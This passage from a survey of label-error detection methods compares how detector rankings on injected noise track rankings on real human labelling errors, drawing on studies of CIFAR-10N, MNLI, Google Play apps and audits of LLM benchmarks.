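Five of the settings use the CIFAR-10 photographs, so comparing them shows how well each injected test predicts the order of detectors on human errors. In table order, the eight detectors rank 7, 8, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6 and 2 in the 20% uniform test, and 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 4 and 1 on the aggregate set. The squared differences between these ranks sum to 30, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 180/504, or 0.64. The next table gives this coefficient for every pairing, first for the eight detectors and then for all 25.

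| Test used as predictor | Aggregate set, 8 detectors | Worst set, 8 detectors | Aggregate set, all 25 | Worst set, all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Uniform, 50% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Pair-flip, 20% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| The other CIFAR-10N set | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Pair-flips predict the order of the eight detectors on real errors well, and 20% uniform noise predicts it poorly. Noise structure is not all that matters, however, because raising the uniform rate to 50% also improves the prediction. Compared with 20% uniform noise, this improvement is about two thirds as large as that from pair-flips on the worst set, and slightly larger than that from pair-flips on the aggregate set. A closer match to the real error rate cannot explain the improvement on the aggregate set, because its rate is 9%, which is much further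 from 50% than from 20%.

Near-ties better explain part of the disagreement. Four of the eight detectors are within about 0.1 points of each other in the 20% uniform test, so their order means little. If we count them as tied, the correlations rise from 0.64 to 0.80 and from 0.21 to 0.41.

The last row of the table compares the two CIFAR-10N sets, which contain human labels for the same photographs. The detector ranking on each set predicts the ranking on the other with a coefficient of only 0.72 to 0.74, and several tests with injected noise have coefficients at least as high. The coefficients are also imprecise, because two unrelated rankings of eight detectors reach 0.64 about one time in twenty, and these eight detectors are variations on one design, with scores calculated from the same training runs.

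Including all 25 detectors reverses the conclusion about pair-flips, largely because of the detectors that use cross-validation. This table compares in-sample and cross-validated versions of three scores, again by the percentage of errors missed. The third score flags every label that differs from the predicted class and is the simplest baseline for confident learning.

| Score (in-sample / cross-validated) | Uniform 20% | Pair-flip 20% | Aggregate set | Worst set |
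|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, last epoch | 9.4 / 10.9 | 11.7 / 29.1 | 33.4 / 29.9 | 15.0 / 15.7 |
| Mean margin | 7.1 / 7.9 | 8.3 / 18.7 | 23.9 / 25.7 | 13.1 / 14.9 |
| Prediction differs from label | 8.6 / 9.3 | 10.9 / 33.1 | 38.0 / 29.5 | 15.9 / 16.9 |

Under pair-flips, cross-validation roughly doubles or triples the number of missed errors. On human errors it makes a modest difference, and on the aggregate set it helps the two scores that use a single checkpoint. Pickler and colleagues suggest that cross-validation might hurt because each model trains on less data and because scores from different models may not be comparable. Both problems would do more damage under pair-flips, where the small log-odds gap leaves less room for error. On the aggregate set, the network had probably memorised many wrong labels by the last epoch, which cross-validation prevents. However, averaging the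 in-sample margin over epochs was a better remedy and required less computation.

Confident learning is also normally run with cross-validation, so a pair-flip test puts it at a disadvantage. On every real dataset, though, it still trailed the averaged-probability margin. Pickler and colleagues repeated the comparison at the list length that confident learning produces, to check whether the fixed budget explained the gap. With pruning by noise rate, confident learning missed 42.2% of errors on the aggregate set, compared with 30.6% for the averaged-probability margin. The corresponding figures were 45.7% and 44.4% on Clothing1M, and 52.3% and 27.3% on Food-101N.

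The errors missed by choosing the wrong detector matter more than the correlation. The mean margin is the best of the 25 detectors in both uniform tests. Choosing it would mean missing half a percentage point more errors than necessary on either CIFAR-10N set. In the pair-flip test, the best detector is a version of CTRL that groups examples by how often the prediction differs from the label. Choosing that one would mean missing 2.0 percentage points more errors than necessary on the worst set and 9.2 more on the aggregate set. Uniform flips therefore led to the better choice here, even though they resemble human errors less.

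The averaged-probability margin was among the top three of the 25 detectors in all five CIFAR-10 settings. Most of the changes in rank between settings were among detectors that ranked too low in every setting to be a sensible choice.

The ranking of detectors also varies between real datasets, so the best detector on one may not be the best on another. The eight detectors' rankings on the worst set and Clothing1M have a correlation of 0.90, although the errors in the worst set come from hurried workers and those in Clothing1M come from keywords in online shops. The correlation is only 0.14 between Clothing1M and Food-101N, which were both collected from the web. These datasets differ in their images, classes and networks as well as their errors, so the noise may not be what changes the rankings.

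Pickler and colleagues list instance-dependent noise, and asymmetric noise other than pair-flips, as still to be tested. Wei and colleagues generated synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as CIFAR-10N for other purposes, and testing detectors on them would be a useful addition. Because the transition matrices match, any difference between detectors' results on these labels and on CIFAR-10N's human labels would come from which photographs people mislabel.

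### Detectors that use a pre-trained model

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, compared five detectors that all start from CLIP's image encoder. Their own detector, SEMD, trains a simple classifier on fixed CLIP features, averages its predictions over altered copies of each image, and passes the averages to confident learning. The other four are confident learning with a fully retrained encoder, TracIn, SimiFeat, and a "zero-shot" detector. The zero-shot detector flags an image if CLIP matches it better to another class's name than to its label, so it never learns from the noisy labels.

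The experiments used three kinds of injected noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: uniform noise, pair-flips (called "asymmetric" in the paper), and "confidence-based" noise, which replaces a label with the wrong class that a classifier trained on clean data rates most probable. The human labels are those of a single annotator per image in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Each table cell gives the F1 score for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100, in percent.

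| Detector | Uniform, 60% | Pair-flip, 30% | Confidence-based, 10% | Human, 17% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMD | 97.1 / 89.8 | 96.9 / 85.1 | 90.2 / 58.0 | 86.6 / 73.9 |
| TracIn | 97.0 / 90.8 | 95.8 / 71.5 | 90.6 / 61.8 | 91.4 / 77.4 |
| SimiFeat | 96.8 / 88.1 | 89.6 / 72.3 | 80.1 / 49.8 | 88.4 / 77.0 |
| Confident learning | 76.5 / 73.2 | 96.4 / 75.3 | 85.0 / 57.6 | 88.1 / 74.4 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 95.6 / 88.3 | 87.6 / 68.6 | 63.0 / 32.8 | 77.0 / 77.9 |
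| Flags everything | 75.0 / 75.0 | 46.2 / 46.2 | 18.2 / 18.2 | 29.4 / 57.3 |

SEMD ranks first on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise and pair-flips, but fourth on the human labels. On CIFAR-100's human labels it ranks last. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that its predictions resemble the annotators' labels more than the other detectors' predictions do. If so, it would accept many of the annotators' mistakes.

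The ranking of detectors on uniform noise has a correlation of 0.2 with their ranking on human labels, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For pair-flip noise, the correlation is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and −1 on CIFAR-100, where the ranking is exactly reversed. For confidence-based noise, it is 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and −0.4 on CIFAR-100.

These results look much worse for injected noise than those of Pickler and colleagues, but the comparison is less controlled. It covers only five detectors, which all score within four points of each other on the CIFAR-100 human labels. The noise rates range from 10% to 60%, and F1 depends strongly on the rate. For example, confident learning's F1 of 76.5 at 60% uniform noise is barely better than the score from flagging every label.

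F1 also depends on each detector's threshold. TracIn produces only a ranking, so Srikanth and colleagues set it to flag as many labels as confident learning had. Its F1 falls steeply if it flags many more or fewer, so its good results partly reflect the number taken from confident learning. SimiFeat and SEMD benefited instead from scoring several altered copies of each image. Without this step, SimiFeat's F1 on the human CIFAR-10 labels drops from 88.4 to 82.8.

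The zero-shot detector's results give some support to the idea that outside information helps when many recorded labels are wrong. It was the best of the five detectors on the CIFAR-100 human labels, and also under 60% confidence-based noise, where the recorded labels mislead every detector that learns from them. But avoiding annotators' mistakes helps little if the detector makes more of its own, and on the CIFAR-10 human labels, where only 17% are wrong, the zero-shot detector came last by nearly ten points.

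Srikanth and colleagues also removed the labels that SEMD flagged in two datasets whose real errors had not been located, one of chest X-rays and one of satellite images. When they used 5% of the X-rays, the retrained classifier's AUROC for an enlarged heart rose by 3.3 points, but the gains mostly disappeared with larger amounts of data. They chose how many labels to remove for each class with an expert-labelled validation set, so the improvement also depended on clean labels. They tested only SEMD on these datasets, so the results can't be used to rank detectors.

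### Tabular data

Less evidence compares detectors on real errors in tables. The seven tabular datasets of Pickler and colleagues contain only uniform flips, but the detectors rank differently on them than on photographs with the same type of noise. The averaged-probability margin, the best detector for photographs, loses its advantage. On records of human activity from phone sensors, it missed 8.3% of errors and came eleventh of 25, while a version of CTRL missed 3.9%. On recordings of fetal heartbeats, it missed 30.6%, compared with 20.9% for another version of CTRL. The networks had memorised many wrong labels in both cases, and Pickler and colleagues suggest that CTRL's grouping of examples may cope better with this.

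*Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data* (2025) tests 20 detectors on tabular datasets with different kinds and amounts of injected noise, and on a new genomic dataset with known errors. Most detectors did best at noise rates of 20–30%, where the strongest found about 80% of the errors with a precision of 0.58 to 0.65. At a noise rate of 25%, finding that many errors would mean checking roughly a third of the dataset. Average recall ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 across detectors and average precision from 0.16 to 0.55, so false alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors.

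No detector was best in every test, though detectors that combine several models often beat those that use only one. The summary figures pool the genomic errors with the injected ones, so they can't be used to check whether the detector that did best on injected errors was also the best for the genomic data.

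## Audits of datasets whose true labels are unknown

CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M can serve as tests because people labelled at least some of their examples a second time. Most datasets have only their original labels. To look for errors in those labels, researchers run a detector on the unmodified data. They then ask people to check the flagged labels, or they remove or change those labels, retrain a classifier and measure whether it improves.

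### What a check of flagged labels can measure

Checking only the flagged labels gives a detector's precision on real errors but not its recall. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong. The auditors don't know this total, so they can't calculate what share of the errors the detector found.

| | Labels flagged | Real errors among them | Precision | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
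| Detector A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 420 | 16% |
| Detector B | 500 | 400 | 80% | 100 | 80% |

Auditors who check a sample of each detector's flagged examples will rate detectors A and B as equally good. If they check every flagged example, they will see that B found five times as many errors as A, but they won't know whether B found most of the errors in the dataset.

Estimating recall requires a large sample of unflagged labels. Among 200 random labels that B did not flag, about two are wrong on average, but the auditors could easily find none, which would suggest a recall of 100%, or five, which would suggest 63%. Another option is to compare the detector with a separate expert review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) does this with 50 bioinformatics tasks, 17 of which experts had revised, but warns that the experts may not have found every fault.

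An audit can still rank detectors without knowing their recall if they all flag the same number of labels in the same dataset, because the one with the highest precision has then found the most errors. Sweeney (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, compared three detectors on MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Sweeney relabelled 102 flagged pairs per detector and found precisions of 88% for Dataset Cartography, 55% for confident learning and 9.8% for an ensemble of simple classifiers. The first two samples came from the 500 most suspect pairs, but the ensemble's came from about 14,000 tied for first place, so its low precision may partly reflect the longer list.

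Retraining a network without the flagged data is a less direct test of a detector. A network that Sweeney retrained without the pairs flagged by confident learning was 35.4% accurate, compared with 76.0% when the same number of pairs was removed at random. But the first network also gave the same answer for every pair in a second test set, so its training had probably failed.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

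*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports the best-known audit, which covers ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to estimate the number of errors in each dataset and flagged that many labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

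The last column of the table counts an error only if most workers agreed on the detector's suggested replacement or, for reviews, on a different sentiment.

| Dataset | Labels checked | Share confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate | Error rate with agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% | 3.18% |
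| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% | 0.74% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% | 2.86% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% | 5.67% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 88% | 1.09% | 0.29% |
| IMDb | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% | 0.69% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% | 1.61% |
| AudioSet | 307 | 90% | 1.35% | not given |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out errors that confident learning missed. But it also includes many doubtful cases. For 552 of the 725 supposed errors in IMDb, the workers could not agree on any answer. Across the nine datasets with a breakdown, the average error rate falls from 3.5% to 1.7% if we count only the errors for which workers agreed on a replacement label.

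The audit tested only one detector, so it doesn't rank detectors. That detector's precision ranged from 15% to 90% across datasets, so precision figures from different datasets can't be used to compare detectors.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, suspected that some workers had answered without reading, so they had the flagged IMDb and Amazon examples checked again with stricter controls. The share confirmed as errors fell from 55% to 41% for IMDb and from 73% to 51% for Amazon, which would lower the estimated error rates to 2.2% and 2.7%.

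The original Amazon workers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance. Their agreement was 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.556 in the recheck. The new workers accepted 117 of the 302 labels that the original workers had agreed to replace, and rejected 106 of the 268 that the original workers had accepted.

### Three detectors on Google Play apps

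Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (September 2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, reported running three detectors on 870,514 apps from Google's app store. An earlier team had looked for each app twice and labelled it "removed" if it was gone the second time and "stable" if it was still there. Researchers use these labels to train classifiers that predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules. But a developer may have withdrawn a harmless app, and Google may not yet have caught a spam app. In both cases, the label is wrong as a record of policy enforcement. Nobody recorded why any app disappeared, so the true labels are unknown.

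The table shows the detectors' default settings. The last two columns give the change in a classifier's AUROC after removing the flagged apps from its training data, and the AUROC of a classifier trained only on flagged apps.

| Detector | An app is suspect if | Apps flagged | Change after removal | Trained on flagged apps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | it is unusual among apps with the same label | 43,527 (5%) | −0.002 | 0.60 |
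| Neighborhood Disagreement | most of its five nearest neighbours have the other label | 232,125 (27%) | −0.005 | 0.36 |
| Prediction Inconsistency | a cross-validated linear classifier predicts the other label | 264,694 (30%) | −0.023 | 0.24 |
| All three agree | | 7,598 (0.9%) | −0.0003 | 0.25 |
| At least one | | 392,954 (45%) | −0.022 | 0.39 |

The small overlap is mainly due to Isolation Forest, which flags only 5% of apps and detects unusual apps rather than labels that conflict with the features. The other two detectors have 129,284 flagged apps in common, nearly twice the 70,600 expected if their flags were unrelated. These shared apps make up 15% of all apps and 17% of those that Isolation Forest flagged, so Isolation Forest's flags are almost unrelated to theirs.

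On 385,356 apps, some detectors flagged the label and others did not, so at least one was wrong each time. Even if the three detectors shared these mistakes equally, each would have made more than 128,000, so at least one must have made that many. The disagreement does not show which detector is best or how many labels are wrong. The 7,598 labels that all three flagged are not confirmed errors either, because the detectors use the same descriptive data about each app and could make the same mistake.

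Flipping the labels of the jointly flagged apps changed the classifier's AUROC from 0.7941 to 0.7935. This drop is weak evidence that the original labels were right, because the flips affected fewer than 1% of labels. The test labels contain the same kinds of error, which can make a better classifier look worse.

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues see stronger evidence of label errors in the last column of the table. A classifier trained only on the jointly flagged apps had an AUROC of 0.25, far below chance, so it had learned the reverse of the usual pattern. But Prediction Inconsistency selects apps whose labels contradict the usual pattern, so a classifier trained on them would learn the reverse even if every label were correct.

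Two malware scanners provide more independent evidence. Among "removed" apps that at least five antivirus engines flagged and Quark Engine rated as risky, the joint flags were 0.43 times as common as among all "removed" apps. The ratio was 0.58 for Prediction Inconsistency, 0.64 for Neighborhood Disagreement and 0.92 for Isolation Forest. The first two methods therefore seem better than Isolation Forest at avoiding labels that are probably correct. However, the ratios may be low because malicious apps are easier to classify than other apps that Google removes. Among "stable" apps that the scanners rated as safe, the flags were about as common as expected once the researchers adjusted for the apps' age.

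### Language models as detectors

Language models can check labels without being trained on them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models judge 640 examples from four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Where the models' combined answer differed from the recorded label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either.

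Two experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and sided with the models in 28% to 62% of the cases where the models disagreed with the original label. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of these disagreements were label errors. The experts agreed with each other on only 76% of cases before discussing them, so their verdicts were also uncertain. Nahum and colleagues assumed that every label the models agreed with was correct, so their study does not measure recall.

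Later audits have similar gaps:

- In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and human inspection found about 30 to be invalid. The paper gives the model's precision as 98%, but only about one of the invalid questions had a wrong answer in the key. Nearly all the rest had problems with automatic grading.
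- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two model-based checks of the same medical calculations. One put the share of wrong labels at 26.6% and the other at 27.3% or more. The totals are close, but two methods can flag equally many labels without flagging the same ones.
- *From Small to Large* (2026) covers 612 medical questions, including a random sample of 60 that all twelve tested models had answered correctly. An audit based only on disagreement would skip these. One model flagged 136 answers and a second upheld 125 of the flags, but clinicians have yet to review them.

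*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) had people check all 375 examples taken from two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% contained errors. Checking every example makes it possible to measure a detector's recall, but it is practical only for small datasets.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared ten detectors on about 19,000 benchmark questions, using the answers of 114 models. Their own detector flags a question if stronger models are less likely to choose the official answer. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The detector found only about 56% of all the faulty questions, because 3% of the 18,290 it did not flag is about 550. A language model judged which questions were faulty, and this favours detectors that rely on the answers of strong models.

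### Do audits reproduce the order found with injected noise?

*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) reports the closest test, which ran 18 detectors on nine English-language datasets. Three had uniform flips in about 5% of labels, and the others had human errors. Two pairs of datasets allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. SST and IMDb both contain film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and GUM and Plank both contain words labelled by part of speech. In Plank, a label counts as wrong if two sets of annotations disagree.

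The table gives the average precision of several detectors. Average precision summarizes precision along the whole ranking, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the error rate.

| Detector | SST, uniform flips | IMDb, human errors | GUM, uniform flips | Plank, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated self-confidence | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Self-confidence averaged over training | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
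| Combined ranking from several detectors | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Mixed labels among neighbours | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Random order | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In both pairs, the best detector on uniform flips is also the best on human errors. Across all nine detectors that produce rankings, Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is 0.77 for film reviews and 0.58 for word labels. But the film-review figure is high mainly because four detectors do badly on both datasets. Among the other five, the coefficient is only 0.30, and self-confidence averaged over training falls from second place to last.

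The order of detectors that only flag labels, without ranking them, changes more on the word labels. Confident learning has the best F1 of the seven on GUM (0.80) but comes fifth on Plank (0.37, against 0.50 for the best). The datasets in each pair also differ in text, size and error rate, so the kind of error may not be the cause.

The answer keys may also favour particular detectors. The known errors in IMDb were all flagged by confident learning in the 2021 audit, so a real error that only another detector finds counts as a false alarm. CoNLL-2003, a set of news articles with labelled names, has the same problem because its corrections came from checking labels that an ensemble had flagged.

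Klie and colleagues' analysis of CoNLL-2003 shows why the type of human error could matter. Some labels were plainly wrong, and others were inconsistent, such as a national football team labelled as a place in one article and an organisation in another. Among errors of medium difficulty, cross-validated self-confidence found 94% of the plain errors and 36% of the inconsistencies. A detector that only looks for words with several different labels found none of the plain errors but 63% of the inconsistencies.

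Chong and colleagues found that three detectors ranked in the same order on injected and real errors, with the injected errors taken from dissenting annotators instead of uniform flips. The detectors used the loss of a pre-trained language model, the loss of an ensemble of three such models, and confident learning with a simpler model. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.66, 0.68 and 0.30 on tweets with injected errors, and 0.58, 0.60 and 0.24 on the real errors in IMDb. Confident learning's lower scores come mostly from the simpler model rather than the scoring rule, since confident learning applied to the ensemble also scored 0.68 on the tweets.
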